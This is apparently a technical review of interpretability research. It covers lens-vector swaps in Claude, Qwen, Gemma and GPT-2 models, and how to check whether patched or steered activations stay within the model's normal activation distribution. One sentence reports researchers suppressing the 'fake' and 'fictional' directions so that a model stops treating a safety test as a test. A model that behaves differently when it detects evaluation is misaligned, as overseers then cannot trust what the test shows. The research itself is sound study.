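The simplest swaps test what a model reports about itself. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as a sport, and then name it. When the model was about to say "Soccer", exchanging the lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" made it say "Rugby". Across categories, the new item always started outside the model's top ten answers, and the swap moved it into the top five in 88% of trials.

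To test whether other directions that encode the same concept might work equally well, the researchers built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a "Tell me about" prompt for a given concept and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into its best approximation by a sum of 16 lens vectors with no negative weights, and the remainder. This report uses "lens space" for the set of states that such short sums can produce, which they call the J-space. The lens-space part held only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. With all changes scaled to the same size, swapping along the lens-space part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

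The experiment shows that the lens-space direction has much more effect per unit of length. Because the parts were compared at equal sizes, it doesn't measure how much each contributes at its normal size. A part with 6–7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

Two-hop questions, like the one about the spider, test whether the model uses an unspoken step to reach an answer. On 50 of these, swapping the intermediate concept made the matching new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For another 90 prompts, the researchers represented each intermediate by its mean activation over other prompts that implied it, minus the mean over all intermediates. They split this vector as before, using 25 lens vectors, which captured 10–15% of its variance. Swapping along the remainder worked in 28%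 of trials, far more often than in the naming experiment.

The remainder could have its effect because later layers use it directly, or because they detect the concept in it and write that concept into the lens space, where the model then uses it. To distinguish these, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the remainder while clamping the concept's lens coordinates, which means holding them at their values from the unmodified run.

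| Swap along | Naming an item (new item in top five) | Two-hop question (new answer first) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Lens-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect therefore passes through the lens space. However, the clamp also keeps the old concept in place. With "spider" held at its usual strength in the lens coordinates and "ant" written everywhere else, the model receives two conflicting signals, and the lens coordinates have the larger effect. This is good evidence that later layers rely more on the lens coordinates than on the remainder, but weaker evidence that the model would not use the remainder if the two agreed.

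If the "France" direction is a general-purpose representation, a single swap should work for many questions. The researchers tested this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four kinds of question for each. For example, the same replacement of "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in its lens direction before the swap. Countries were the most strongly present and swapped best, while number words did worst. Either the model handles small numbers outside the lens space, or the lens vectors for number words don't align with the model's own representation of them.

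### Ruling out a smuggled-in answer

The "spider" vector might contain a little of "8", and the "ant" vector a little of "6". Swapping the animals would then also swap the answers, even if the model never used the animal. In that case, swapping "8" for "6" directly should start to work at the same depth as swapping the animals. Gurnee and colleagues applied both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers. Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as the animal, took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17%, so the model used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer.

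A rhyming couplet gives a different kind of support. After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped the vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, and it is hard to see how the vector for "light" could have encoded "morning" in the way the vector for "ant" might encode "6".

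The control seems less clear-cut in other models. On some prompts in the Qwen replication, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate.

### Readable but not used

A concept can appear in a readout without affecting the output. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question that followed. When asked for the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all of these tasks, so the researchers could not have determined from the readouts alone which tasks depended on it.

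Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found the same between two tokens of a single prompt in Gemma-3-4B, a smaller open model. On "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Texas" was readable at the token "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the last token. Swapping it for "California" at the "Dallas" token changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, and similar swaps gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. Swaps at the last token did so in at most 8%, and for the Dallas prompt the swap made the model say "California". The model apparently computes the capital from "Texas" at the "Dallas" token. At the last token, the lens vector for "Texas" acts more as an instruction to say the word.

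The averaged Jacobian, applied to unmodified runs, shows which concepts are readable and where. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 some layers later, and 49 only near the final layers of Opus 4.5. Interventions are needed to conclude that the model computes with a concept. In the arithmetic case, activation patching showed that each number mattered at about the depth where the lens had shown it. For the two-hop questions, the evidence comes from the swaps. The claim that lens directions are special also requires the comparison with other directions and the clamping.

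Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, found a similar contrast in Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They planted falsehoods in prompts and picked 25 cases where the model repeated the falsehood although the true answer was readable in its middle layers. Removing the lens direction of the false word restored the right answer in 11 of them. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true word's direction restored none. They also trained a linear classifier that distinguished true from false in the model's activations with 77% accuracy, but removing its direction did not change the answers.

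That comparison is imperfect because the classifier's direction represents truth in general, while the lens direction represents a particular wrong word. Removing a word's direction may also work mainly by making the model less likely to output that word. The same doubt applies when Gurnee and colleagues remove the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" to make a model stop treating a safety test as a test.

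### Errors in the directions

The average Jacobian approximates the directions a model uses, and the error matters more when researchers use these directions to change activations than when they use them to read activations. Suppose the model represents a concept along a direction u, and the lens vector v has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with u. If the activation is 10u, the lens reads a strength of 8, which is a little low but enough to show that the concept is present. Removing the component along v leaves 3.6 of the original 10 along u and adds a component of 4.8 in a perpendicular direction that was empty before. Subtracting more of v to remove the remaining 3.6 also increases the perpendicular component, which other parts of the network may respond to.

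*MicroLens* roughly estimates the size of the loss by comparing each swap with copying the whole activation from a prompt about the new entity. Lens swaps at the entity's own token gave the new answer for 73% of pairs on questions such as a country's capital, and for 45% on the company behind a product. Random changes of the same size worked for at most 1%. On a separate set of pairs, the swaps did 79% and 62% as well, respectively, as copying the full activation at the same layer. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer. The swaps moved the activation by only 1–5% of its length, but the size of a change is weak evidence of whether the new state is normal for the model.

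The swaps failed on antonyms and English-to-French translation, working for at most 1% of pairs, while copying the whole activation still worked for 80% and 88% respectively. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging. A country's name has much the same effect in every text, so its average direction represents that effect well. "Flat" has 24 senses in the dictionary they used, and its effect depends on which sense it has in the text. Words with more senses ranked lower in the lens at their own token. By the layer where the context had settled the sense and the lens could show the word, information about it had often already passed to later tokens, so the swap came too late.

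They also found that the best direction depends on the purpose. Adding the logit lens direction to the last token's state made the model output a given word for at least 90% of items from layer 6–8 of 34 onward, while the Jacobian lens direction did so only from layer 22–30. The Jacobian lens was far better for changing what the model computes at later tokens from a country's name. At the layer where the Jacobian lens swap worked best, the logit lens swap gave the new capital for only 2% of pairs.

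Another limitation is that the lens has only one vector per token, so concepts without a single-token name have none. "Blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues propose a substitute, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they average the activations at the end of passages that the word would naturally complete, subtract the average for all other words, and correct for the covariance of the activations. Exchanging "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" with the template lens changed the stated nationality of a composer from Russian to German, while exchanging the first fragments of the two names did not. The method worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens.

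Its justification is the Gaussian identity that Yan and colleagues use. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers and skips the intermediate step, a weakness one would expect from the difference between regression and derivatives.

### Replications on other models

A partial replication in Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced several of the Claude experiments with a lens fitted on only 25 texts. The fit skipped the first four tokens of each text because their activations were unusually large. The small number of texts fits the original paper's tests, in which a lens averaged over ten texts already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens. The control for smuggled-in answers came out less clearly in Qwen.

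Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each encode a whole phrase. The Qwen group also found that some of these, meaning roughly "what does this mean", appeared in the readouts on ambiguous sentences, such as after a line of verse with no sign yet that it was a poem. They appeared more often on punctuation than on ordinary words. Subtracting their lens vectors made the model worse at working out the context. The group treats this result as preliminary, since subtracting a vector can also simply damage the model.

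Another researcher got the opposite result on GPT-2. They fitted the Jacobian lens to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million), then measured how highly it and the logit lens each ranked the word the model was about to predict. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. It was also worse at predicting the words one to five positions ahead. Fitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 made no difference.

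The choice of test partly explains why the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens is also worse at predicting the next word in Sonnet 4.5, and the GPT-2 experiments did not look for unspoken intermediate concepts or run any swaps. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The first positions in a text again hurt the Jacobian lens's results. Excluding the first 32 improved its typical rank for the right word in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still far behind the logit lens. The result on later words is harder to dismiss, because the lens averages over later positions to capture what the model may say next.

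Model size may also matter, but it can't be the only factor. In a small trial by Zahedi and colleagues on Gemma-3-1B, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 medium, swapping country names worked 90% of the time with the Jacobian lens and 23% with the logit lens.

### Few positions and few directions

Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 lens vectors are active above chance at a typical position, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activation. This holds from roughly a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output. In earlier layers the readouts are mostly noise, and it isn't clear whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them.

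Yan and colleagues examined the individual position pairs that go into the average. For each pair in Qwen3-8B, they measured how strongly the final state at the later position responds to a change at the earlier one, using the squared size of the Jacobian. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Some of these lay on the diagonal, where a state affects the prediction at its own position. Others formed stripes, because a few positions influenced many later ones or received influence from many earlier ones.

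If the remaining pairs mostly add noise, leaving them out should improve the lens. Yan and colleagues rebuilt it from only the strongest pairs and counted the layer and position combinations in each prompt where the known intermediate concept was among the top ten words.

| Pairs in the average | Mean over six tasks | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 |
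| Strongest 10% | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 |

Filtering helped on average, but not on two-hop questions, the task closest to the swap experiments. A higher count means only that the concept is readable in more places. The filtered lens was not tested in swaps, so whether its directions are better for interventions is unknown. Dropping the diagonal pairs, in an attempt to separate next-word prediction from concept reading, made both worse.

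Sensitivity is also concentrated in a small share of the directions within a single state. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, computed the Jacobian from an activation to the logits separately for each context, weighting the logits by the probabilities the model gives the words. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the sensitivity was spread over the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. These directions changed with the context, and the same direction could promote a concept in one text and suppress it in another, which an average Jacobian cannot represent. This context dependence may be one reason why swaps along a fixed lens vector succeed in only 54 to 70% of two-hop questions.

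Shafran and Geva also measured which words gained probability when they added a concept's direction to an activation. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the gain went to the 2.5% of the vocabulary that the unmodified model already ranked most likely. Words outside this set gained much probability only at strengths where the text had already become less fluent, most clearly in Llama and Mistral. The target of a lens swap probably falls within the set in most cases, because it usually belongs to the same category as the original answer, such as another number of legs or another capital city.

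## The normal activation distribution and how departures from it are measured

After a patch, an ablation, a steering vector or a lens swap, the network continues computing from a state that the experimenter created. To judge whether the model could have produced a similar state by itself, we need to describe the states it normally produces and measure how far the altered state is from them.

### Normal for which inputs, and where

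The normal activation distribution is the distribution of states an unmodified model produces at a given place on a stated set of inputs. It depends on the inputs, the layer and the token position. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a generative model on a billion residual stream states from web text, taken from the middle layer of a Llama model at every position except the special token that opens a document. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used 3,000 trivia questions and looked at single positions, such as the line break right after the model's answer. A state from the middle of a recipe would be ordinary in the web collection but very unusual at that line break.

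Grant and colleagues use a narrower definition. If an intervention is supposed to turn a state of class B into one of class A, they compare the result with the normal states of class A only. A state that the model often produces for class B then counts as a departure.

The definition also applies to one location in the network at a time. When a researcher copies the whole residual stream at "Tower" from one prompt into another, the copied vector passes any test of normality at that position because the model produced it. But the states at neighbouring positions still come from the second prompt, and the model may never produce that combination.

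### Support, density, manifold and convex hull

Researchers use several terms with different meanings for the region of normal states. Suppose a model's states lie on a thin ring of radius 1 in a plane, with 90% of them on the left half.

- The support is the set of states that can occur, here the whole ring.
- The density describes how common each state is. States on the right half are in the support but have a low density.
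- The manifold is a smooth surface, usually with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, on or near which the states lie. Here it is the ring itself, a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional plane.
- The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the observed states, here the filled disc.

The centre of the ring is in the convex hull of the normal states, but it is a full radius away from every one of them. Mean ablation always replaces an activation with a point in the hull, because a mean is a weighted average. If the states were spread evenly around the ring, that point would be the centre.

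The hull of a sample can also be too small. Llama 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, but the hull of 2,000 sampled states has at most 1,999, so a new normal state will almost certainly lie outside it.

Grant and colleagues call an altered state divergent if it is outside the support of its intended class. Taken literally, this definition covers nearly every altered state. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length has finitely many possible inputs, and so finitely many possible states at any place in the network. Adding a steering vector will almost never produce one of them exactly. In practice, it is more useful to measure how close the altered state is to states that occur.

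### Why mixing normal coordinates can give an abnormal state

Patching single neurons can produce a state outside the normal region even when every neuron keeps a normal value. Grant and colleagues prove this for a disc. Let the normal states fill a disc of radius r around a centre c, and take two of them, c + u and c + v, where u and v have length r or less. A patch that takes the first coordinate from c + u and the second from c + v gives

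c + (u₁, v₂),

whose distance from the centre is √(u₁² + v₂²). If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), the two states are on the edge of the disc and the patched state is c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 1.41r. Yet each of its coordinates is a value that some normal state has, so checking the neurons one by one would not reveal the problem.

Most patches on a disc are less extreme. If the states fill the disc evenly and the researcher picks the original and source states at random, about 9% of patches land outside. Correlated neurons make departures larger. If two neurons always rise and fall together, the normal states lie on a line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from (1, 1) into (−1, −1) gives (1, −1), which is far from the line.

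Grant and colleagues call a set of states patch-closed if taking some coordinates from one member and the rest from another always gives a member. They prove that, for any number of coordinates, a set is patch-closed exactly when it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. We can build any such combination from a patch-closed set by starting with a member that has the right first coordinate, then patching in the second from a member that has the right second coordinate, and so on. Each patch gives another member of the set, so the final combination is also a member.

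Among convex sets, which contain the line segment between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes satisfy this condition. Some non-convex sets also satisfy it, such as the four corners of a square, which are the possible joint activations of two neurons that switch on and off independently.

For any convex set that isn't such a box, the theorem guarantees that at least one pair of normal states and one choice of coordinates will produce a patched state outside the set. It doesn't establish how often this happens, how far the patched state lands from the normal ones, or whether the departure affects any conclusion. Some departures are harmless because they don't change what later layers compute. The theorem also doesn't apply to patches that replace the whole vector.

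### What each measure can miss

Imagine a residual stream with only three numbers. In normal states, the first is between 90 and 110, the second is between −5 and 5, and the third is always 0. The large first number stands for whatever all states at that place have in common. Suppose an intervention changes (100, 5, 0) to (100, 5, 8).

The norm ratio divides the length of the altered state by the length of the original. Here it is 1.003, well within the normal variation in length. Cosine similarity compares directions, with 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The altered state has a cosine of 0.997 with the original, whereas two normal states, (100, 5, 0) and (100, −5, 0), have a cosine of only 0.995. The altered state therefore looks normal by both measures, even though the model never produces an 8 in the third place. Both measures compare the altered state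 with the original and not with the distribution, so the opposite error is also possible: a state copied from a very different prompt may have a low cosine with the original and still be normal.

A principal-component plot shows the states along the two directions in which they vary most, so a reader can compare normal and altered states by eye. If we fit the two directions to the normal states in the example, the plot shows only the first two numbers and omits the 8. Grant and colleagues fit the directions to normal and altered states together, so a large departure is more likely to show, but a smaller one can still lie in the thousands of directions left out.

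A plot can miss differences between generated and real states. In Luo and colleagues' work on Llama 8B, states from their generative model looked nearly the same as real ones in a plot after 20 sampling steps. But the Fréchet distance between generated and real states, which compares the means and covariances of the two sets, was still 5.93 after 1,000 steps, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real states.

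Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from an altered state to the closest state in a stored sample of normal ones. It depends on the size of the sample, and in a space with thousands of dimensions even two normal states are usually far apart, so it is only meaningful when compared with the same distance for fresh normal states. It also does not detect collapse, where an intervention removes the variety among states. For example, if half of the normal states are at 0 on some scale and half are at 10, and an intervention moves all of them to 0, every altered state has a nearest-neighbour distance of 0.

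The Earth Mover's Distance detects the collapse because it compares whole distributions. It treats two sets of states as piles of earth and computes the least work, meaning mass times distance, needed to turn one pile into the other. In the example, half of the earth has to move a distance of 10, so the result is 5. But because the distance averages over all states, it can hide a few extreme ones. If an intervention leaves 99 states alone and moves one by 100, the distance is at most 1. Even two samples of natural states never match exactly, so the distance between them is above zero, and researchers need it as a baseline.

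Grant and colleagues also use a manifold-based measure, which fits a flat surface through the normal states nearest to an altered state and computes how far the altered state is from that surface. In the three-number example, the surface contains only the first two directions, so the distance is 8 and the departure is obvious.

### Departures in three common methods

Grant and colleagues applied these measures to three kinds of intervention. For each kind, they matched every altered state with a normal state it was meant to imitate, and computed the natural-to-natural baseline from those normal states.

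- Mean-difference patching is steering with a difference of two group means. They repeated an earlier experiment on how models link entities to their attributes, using 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They compared 2,000 of its reconstructions with real activations at layer 25 of the same model.
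- Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) learns new axes for the activation space so that some of the new coordinates hold one variable in a hypothesis about the model, then patches only those coordinates. They used a published experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model and 1,000 altered states.

The Earth Mover's Distance was above the baseline for all three methods, and the altered states were separate from the normal ones in principal-component plots. For mean-difference patching, Grant and colleagues plotted layer 10 because it had the smallest distance of any layer, so the plot doesn't exaggerate the problem. These interventions often change behaviour as intended, so successfully steering an answer doesn't show that the state was normal. Grant and colleagues add that the departures don't by themselves make the methods invalid.

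Luo and colleagues found the same for other sparse autoencoders, which adds to the limited evidence from three experiments that departures are common. In Llama 1B, the Fréchet distance between reconstructions and real activations was 1.99, nine times the distance of 0.22 between two sets of real activations. In Llama 8B, the corresponding distances were 6.91 and 2.60.

### A check on a study of verbal confidence

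Kumaran and colleagues tested for departures from the normal activation distribution in their own experiments, which few studies do. They asked Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, showed it its own answer and had it rate how likely the answer was to be right, in ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence only when asked or has already stored it by the line break after the answer. They steered, patched and mean-ablated the state at that line break and, as a control, at the token after it.

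They described the normal range by comparing activations from different trials with one another at the same position. At the line break, the 5th to 95th percentiles were 0.998 to 1.000 for the cosine and 0.90 to 1.10 for the norm ratio. These are the values for the interventions at layer 25, where the effects of the line break were about strongest:

| Altered state at the line break | Cosine with the original | Norm ratio |
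|---|---|---|
| Steering towards high confidence, strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| Steering towards low confidence, strength 2 | 0.999 | 1.04 |
| Steering towards high confidence, strength 5 | 0.992 | 0.91 |
| Steering towards low confidence, strength 5 | 0.994 | 1.10 |
| Corrupted state that patching repairs | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.995 |

Kumaran and colleagues write that all cosines exceeded 0.99 and that the cosines and norm ratios were "well within the natural pairwise distribution". That description fits steering at strength 2, patching and mean ablation, but not steering at strength 5, where both cosines are below the 5th percentile. The same happened at the control token, where the cosines were 0.993 and 0.995 and the 5th percentile was 0.997. A threshold of 0.99 is too loose for states that are this similar to begin with. A cosine of 0.998 is an angle of 3.6° and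 a cosine of 0.992 is 7.3°, so the strongest steering turned the state about twice as far as the edge of the normal range. The norm ratios stayed in range, though one was at the limit.

Most of the interventions pass the check, but the strongest steering they tested with it fails. They also report effects at strength 10, which must move the state even further. A cosine below the 5th percentile doesn't prove that the model never produces such a state, since 5% of normal pairs also fall there.

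Steering moved the line break and the control token out of their normal range by about the same amount, but only steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, so a general disturbance from unusual states can't easily explain the effect. This argument is weaker if later layers hardly read the control token, because a disturbance there would then do nothing. The swap experiment avoids this problem by copying the line-break state from another trial, so the vector is one that the model produced. States from low-confidence trials lowered the stated confidence and states from high-confidence trials raised it, so the finding doesn't depend on steering at strength 5.

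### How outputs respond to moves away from normal states

Researchers can also test how the rest of the network responds to a state, instead of measuring distances. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, started from a theory about superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others. A network that computes this way should therefore suppress small deviations.

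Researchers rotated the last token's state near the start of GPT-2 small in a random direction while keeping its length fixed. For states from real text, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. For artificial states drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output changed immediately. The researchers called the region around a real state where the output barely changes an activation plateau. A measure that compares only mean and covariance, such as the Fréchet distance, would not distinguish the artificial states from the real ones.

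*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) applies the same test to artificial states built from sparse autoencoder features. For 1,000 states of each type, it measures how many steps towards a random activation it takes to change the state at layer 11 by a set amount. The artificial states didn't have the plateaus that real states have, although they had behaved like real states in a test of which directions the model is sensitive to.

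Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, compared pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They replaced the state after the first layer with 50 mixtures along the straight line between the two prompts' states, and measured how far the final state moved. Along that line, the final state hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", it changed almost linearly. They concluded that the residual stream has large stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts share a region.

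Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights showed almost no jump. This is another reason to be careful with the convex hull, because a state halfway between two normal states is inside the hull but may be on a boundary, where a tiny change in the state has a large effect on the output.

Later experiments on GPT-2 Large traced the plateaus to the feed-forward blocks. Freezing the outputs of those blocks removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference. The plateaus also became flatter as more layers separated the change from the measurement. The Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks were small on the plateaus and rose sharply at the boundaries, so a gradient taken on a plateau can miss a large effect, as it does when attention is saturated.

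Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that moving towards another real state changed the output sooner than moving towards a random one, which would suggest that the network is more sensitive to the directions it uses. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. The direction from the current state to another is the other state minus the current one, so moving along it partly erases the current state. When they used the difference between two other states instead, real and random differences had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since added a note to the report saying he is less confident in the original result.

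Lee and Heimersheim also examined why replacing a state with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction changes GPT-2's predictions much more than a random move of the same length. The gap mostly closed when they gave the random moves the covariance of real activations, though the amount varied by layer. This suggests that the gap, which had looked like a defect of the reconstructions, arises largely because real activations vary little in most random directions.

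Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, repeated the search for sensitive directions with better controls. They rotated states at layer 2 and recorded the angle at which the plateau ended, first along single directions and then along mixtures of two. Let x and y be how far a mixed move goes along each direction, as a fraction of the distance that direction needs by itself. The plateau ended where

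xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, only the overall size of the move matters, so moving along an even mixture of directions ends the plateau at the same distance as moving along a single one. If p is above 2, the move along the mixture has to be larger, so the network is more sensitive to the single directions than to their mixtures.

In Gemma-2-9B, directions that separate concepts, such as male from female or one language from another, gave an average p of 2.42. The most active sparse autoencoder directions gave 2.28, while random directions, principal components and differences between randomly paired activations gave 2.03 to 2.05. The result for concept directions held in five other models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. At a p of 2.42, an even mixture of two directions has to go only about 6% further than a single direction, so the preference for single directions is consistent but small. It may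 be larger for the directions the model actually uses. In a small network whose true features were known, p was 3 to 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions were moderately misaligned with those features.

Plateaus in Gemma-2-9B are somewhat surprising because Janiak and colleagues named Gemma as the exception among the model families they tried. The two tests differ, since one moves between real states and the other rotates a state towards a chosen direction.

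Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus may have another cause. Normal states may lie near a low-dimensional manifold, and later layers may map small departures back onto it without treating any feature direction specially.

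## When an off-distribution state undermines a causal conclusion

Distance measures show how far an altered state is from the normal ones, but not whether the gap matters for what a researcher wants to conclude. Most conclusions from interventions rest on an argument like this:

1. Replacing part of a state made the model behave as if some variable, such as the landmark in the prompt, had a new value.
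2. The altered state can stand in for a normal one, so later layers process it as they would a state from a real input with that value.
3. Therefore, in normal runs, the model stores the variable in that part of the state and uses it to produce the behaviour.

An intervention experiment measures the change in behaviour, but researchers usually assume that the altered state can stand in for a normal one. That assumption can fail for a state close to the normal ones or hold for one far from them.

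### Departures that later layers ignore

Suppose the next step in a network adds two numbers, h₁ + h₂. An intervention that changes the state from (3, 2) to (4, 1) leaves the sum at 5, so nothing after the sum can change, even if the model never produces (4, 1) by itself. The change (1, −1) is in the null space of the weights (1, 1), meaning that the weights map it to zero.

Grant and colleagues extend the idea from a weight matrix to any function ψ, such as everything between the altered layer and the output. For a set of states X, the behavioural null-space contains every change v for which

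ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X.

A departure of this kind is harmless to a claim about ψ as a whole, but it can undermine a claim about a step inside ψ. In the example, h₁ normally contributes 3 to the sum but contributes 4 after the intervention, so a researcher who measures its contribution in the altered run gets the wrong number. Similarly, a change might disturb layer 15 and disappear by layer 20. The output would be the same, but a measurement at layer 15 would not describe normal processing.

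A harmless departure can also come from an unusual combination of normal values. Suppose two quantities, a and b, rise and fall together, so that one input gives (4, 4) and another gives (1, 1). Suppose also that later layers use only the sign of b. Copying b from the second input into the first gives (4, 1). The model never produces this pair, but b is still positive, so the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues consider this harmless to a claim about which directions affect the output. They add that a researcher may want such a departure, to test that a direction has no effect. We therefore can't list all harmless departures without first specifying the claim.

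They also propose a practical test, which takes the part of an altered state that nearby normal states of the intended class cannot account for, adds that part to other normal states, and checks whether the output changes. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried it on a small classifier into which they had built hidden pathways. With each detector's threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful departures, the test wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless null-space departures, while three measures of distance from the normal states wrongly flagged 93% or more.

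### A class flip through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues use a small network to show how a hidden pathway can produce the expected answer. Its state has four numbers, which feed three ReLU units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two normal states, with means of (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between these means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B state to turn it into class A.

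| State | Four numbers | Units 1, 2, 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The patch flips both states to class A, so an experiment that recorded only the class would count two successes. But in case 1, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is 0 on every normal state. The patch does cause the flip, but the network never uses unit 3 to recognize class A on normal states. In case 2, the score comes from unit 1, which also recognizes one of the normal A states. But a third of unit 1's weighted input comes from h₄, which is always 0 in normal A states, so the patch is better evidence about unit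 1 than about which inputs normally drive it.

The paper's remedy is to project the patched state onto the convex hull of the normal class A states. Unit 3 then switches off and the class returns to B. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the departure caused the flip, but projection also undoes the flip in case 2, where unit 3 played no part. The hull here is the line segment between the two A states, and its closest point to either patched state is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are 0 there, so the score is 0 and the network does not classify the average of its class A states as class A.

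Like the centre of the ring in the earlier example, the midpoint is not close to any normal state. Clamping unit 3 to 0, its value on all normal states, is a more specific test. This lowers the score in case 1 to 0 and leaves the score in case 2 at 0.25, so by this test, only the first flip is due to the hidden pathway.

### A change that appears only in another context

An altered state can also pass every test in one setting and fail in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and extend the same network to illustrate it. A final layer now computes scores for three classes from the units and a number c, which represents the context:

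A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + c − 1

The network chooses the class with the highest score, or the earlier letter in a tie. With c = 0, the patched state from case 1 scores 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and −0.5 for C, so the network chooses A, as intended. C's score for this state is c − 0.5, so the network chooses C once c is above 0.75. The normal A state from case 1 has the same score for A, but its score for C is c − 1, so the network chooses C only when c is above 1.25. The threshold is also 1.25 for the normal B states, and it is 1.5 for the other A state.

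If c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched state therefore leads to class C, although no normal state does. A researcher who tests only contexts with c below 0.75 would see correct behaviour every time, but the patched state is not a substitute for a class A state in general. Researchers cannot feasibly check every context for a language model, so a successful patch supports a conclusion only about contexts like those tested.

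### The subspace illusion

Researchers often patch a single direction inside an activation instead of the whole vector, because a concept rarely fills a whole component. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched state is

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v.

Patching along a direction v replaces the state's component along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as intended even when the model doesn't use that direction.

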